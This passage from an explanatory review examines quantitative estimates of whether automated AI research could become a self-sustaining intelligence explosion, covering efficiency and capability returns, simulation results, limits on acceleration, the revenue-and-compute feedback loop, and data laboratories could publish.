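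Other estimates vary just as much. Tadepalli lists a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues found a central value of 0.83. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise, and they want experiments to replace some of the historical estimates.

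### Separate conditions for capability and efficiency

In Tadepalli's model, which doesn't assume full automation, AI can contribute more to research by doing a larger share of the tasks (capability) or by getting more done with each unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do (efficiency). A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. Capability gains alone spread the same number of AI workers over more and more tasks. For example, a laboratory that can run only a hundred agents has only a hundred extra workers, even if those agents can do every task.

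Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

For capability, he needs to know how quickly the share of work that only people can do is shrinking. Nobody has measured that directly, so he infers it from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He uses the time people took on METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. On his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that remained for people.

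Because the condition assumes fixed compute, he counts only the 46 per cent of growth in time horizons that he attributes to better software. The human-only share then shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year. He divides this rate by the growth of research labour, allows for partial substitution between tasks, and gets capability returns of 3.45.

Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95 per cent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of them, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the data come from years when compute was growing and people did nearly all the research.

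The capability result is less secure than it looks because it depends on very few tasks. Only 15 of the tasks he used took people more than four hours, and his estimate of how much work lies in longer tasks depends on them. Including all tasks over one hour cuts the capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks also can't substitute for one another at all, the returns fall to about 0.5.

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the simulations produce an explosion, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest growth did.

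Tadepalli's central estimate averages four studies that measure rather different things. Half the weight goes to a study of the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. Using that study alone gives efficiency returns of 1.36. But if research effort has tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the average of the four is only 0.84. Choosing between two reasonable measures of research growth is therefore enough to change whether the condition holds.

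Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute. Even if both conditions held, a shortage of that compute could stop the acceleration, as Whitfill and Wu found in one of their two models. But Tadepalli's model may understate what a much better researcher could do, because it treats superhuman research judgement only as a gain in efficiency. His conditions describe what eventually happens as AI improves, so meeting them wouldn't show that an acceleration was about to start.

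### Why an acceleration could be temporary

Even if the loop became self-sustaining, it might not stay that way, because every factor in the condition can fall as AI improves. In that case, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

One cause is that agents run out of improvements they can find, as Cunningham and Shetty argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). A forum version, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, estimates very loosely that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about a month of professional effort. To go further, they needed a better model or better software around it.

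On this view, each generation of models brings a one-time jump. If a new generation arrived every three months and each contributed a month of one person's work, agents would add a third to what one full-time specialist achieved on that problem, but only about 3 per cent to the work of a team of ten. Progress could accelerate only if the jumps got bigger or more frequent.

Agents could also make inference more efficient, as they did for GPT-5.6, so that the same chips run more agents. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first and could push the total over the threshold. They think the second loop is weak at present, because in METR's NanoGPT test, spending more than a few thousand dollars per run on agents brought little further improvement. But the program in that test was already heavily optimised, and inference software may have more room for improvement.

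Algorithmic gains may also depend on growing compute, as most of those that Gundlach and colleagues studied did. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, a laboratory with fixed compute could keep inventing algorithms forever and its models would get no better.

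One of Tadepalli's four studies covers a milder version of this worry. If only gains independent of scale counted, efficiency would grow about 9 per cent a year, and efficiency returns would be 0.1 instead of 1.07. No plausible value for research growth could offset that drop.

Past progress may have depended on scale because laboratories expected to keep getting more chips, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a small training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI labour with fixed compute might look for such algorithms, as university researchers already do to some extent. This is a good reason not to treat the past dependence on scale as a law, but nobody knows how much these algorithms could achieve.

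Research also takes time, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks each round of improvement probably has a minimum length. Suppose each round doubles algorithmic efficiency, and AI shortens the rounds from eight months to a minimum of two. Growth would rise from 2.8-fold to 64-fold a year and then stop accelerating. Such a limit rules out infinite progress in a finite time but still allows extremely fast progress. The length of training runs might set the minimum, although laboratories can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

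Chan and colleagues note that returns must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits. Those limits could be far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI can do all AI research. At the recent pace, that would be 6 to 16 years of progress.

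An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where it can test its ideas quickly, without becoming much better at work where feedback is slow or data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. AI research could then speed up a great deal while having little effect on the economy, and so bring in little extra money for chips.

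### The slower loop through money

If compute is not held fixed, a more capable model also earns more revenue, which the company can use to buy more chips. Those chips train better models and run more experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues add these effects to the condition as separate terms. The total can exceed 1 even if the term for AI labour alone is well below 1.

They haven't yet estimated this version, but their other figures allow a rough attempt. They report that revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. If rising capability caused all of that growth, at 15 ECI points a year, each point brought in about 7 per cent more revenue. Suppose purchases of chips rise in line with revenue, and compute makes up two thirds of research spending:

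| Feedback | All revenue growth due to capability | Half of it due to capability |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour improves algorithms | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.36 | 0.96 |

The first total is above the threshold and the second just below it, so the result depends on how much of AI companies' revenue growth came from better models. Some of it surely came from sales efforts and from customers finding uses for existing models. The calculation also assumes that the 9 per cent response is accurate. Still, it suggests that AI labour and revenue together could sustain an acceleration that AI labour couldn't sustain alone.

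This kind of acceleration would be slower and easier to interrupt, because it depends on building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Laboratories also fund most of their spending with outside investment instead of revenue. Investors can therefore speed up the loop by paying for chips years before the revenue arrives, or stop it if they lose confidence. Revenue also can't triple every year forever. Five years of tripling would multiply it by 243, and the size of the economy would begin to limit the largest companies well before they got that far.

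### What laboratories could publish

Most of the missing numbers already exist inside AI companies, or could if they ran the right tests. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on nearly every part of the loop:

| What a laboratory could publish | What outsiders could then estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including compute used after pretraining | How fast algorithms improve |
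| Efficiency gains measured at several model sizes | How far the gains depend on scale |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, agents and data | How fast research effort grows, and how much agents count |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | How fast human research labour grows |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much models contribute to research |
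| Progress per dollar for agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | How soon agents run out of improvements |
| Revenue, and how the cost of raising money changes as models improve | How strong the loop through money is |

Tadepalli would start by measuring efficiency, meaning how quickly the inference compute needed for a fixed task falls and how much more research it takes to speed up that fall. Companies could measure this on their own models much better than outsiders can infer it from public prices. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such measurements in a standard form, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

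The hardest quantity to measure is how much research effort rises with each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial in which some researchers use a more capable model than others. Comparing models one point apart would be nearly useless, because no trial could reliably distinguish a gain of 9 per cent from one of 15 per cent. With models five points apart, the same two rates would produce gains of about 1.5 times and 2.2 times, which a large trial might distinguish. The laboratory would have to withhold its best model from some of its researchers for long enough to measure what they achieved without it.
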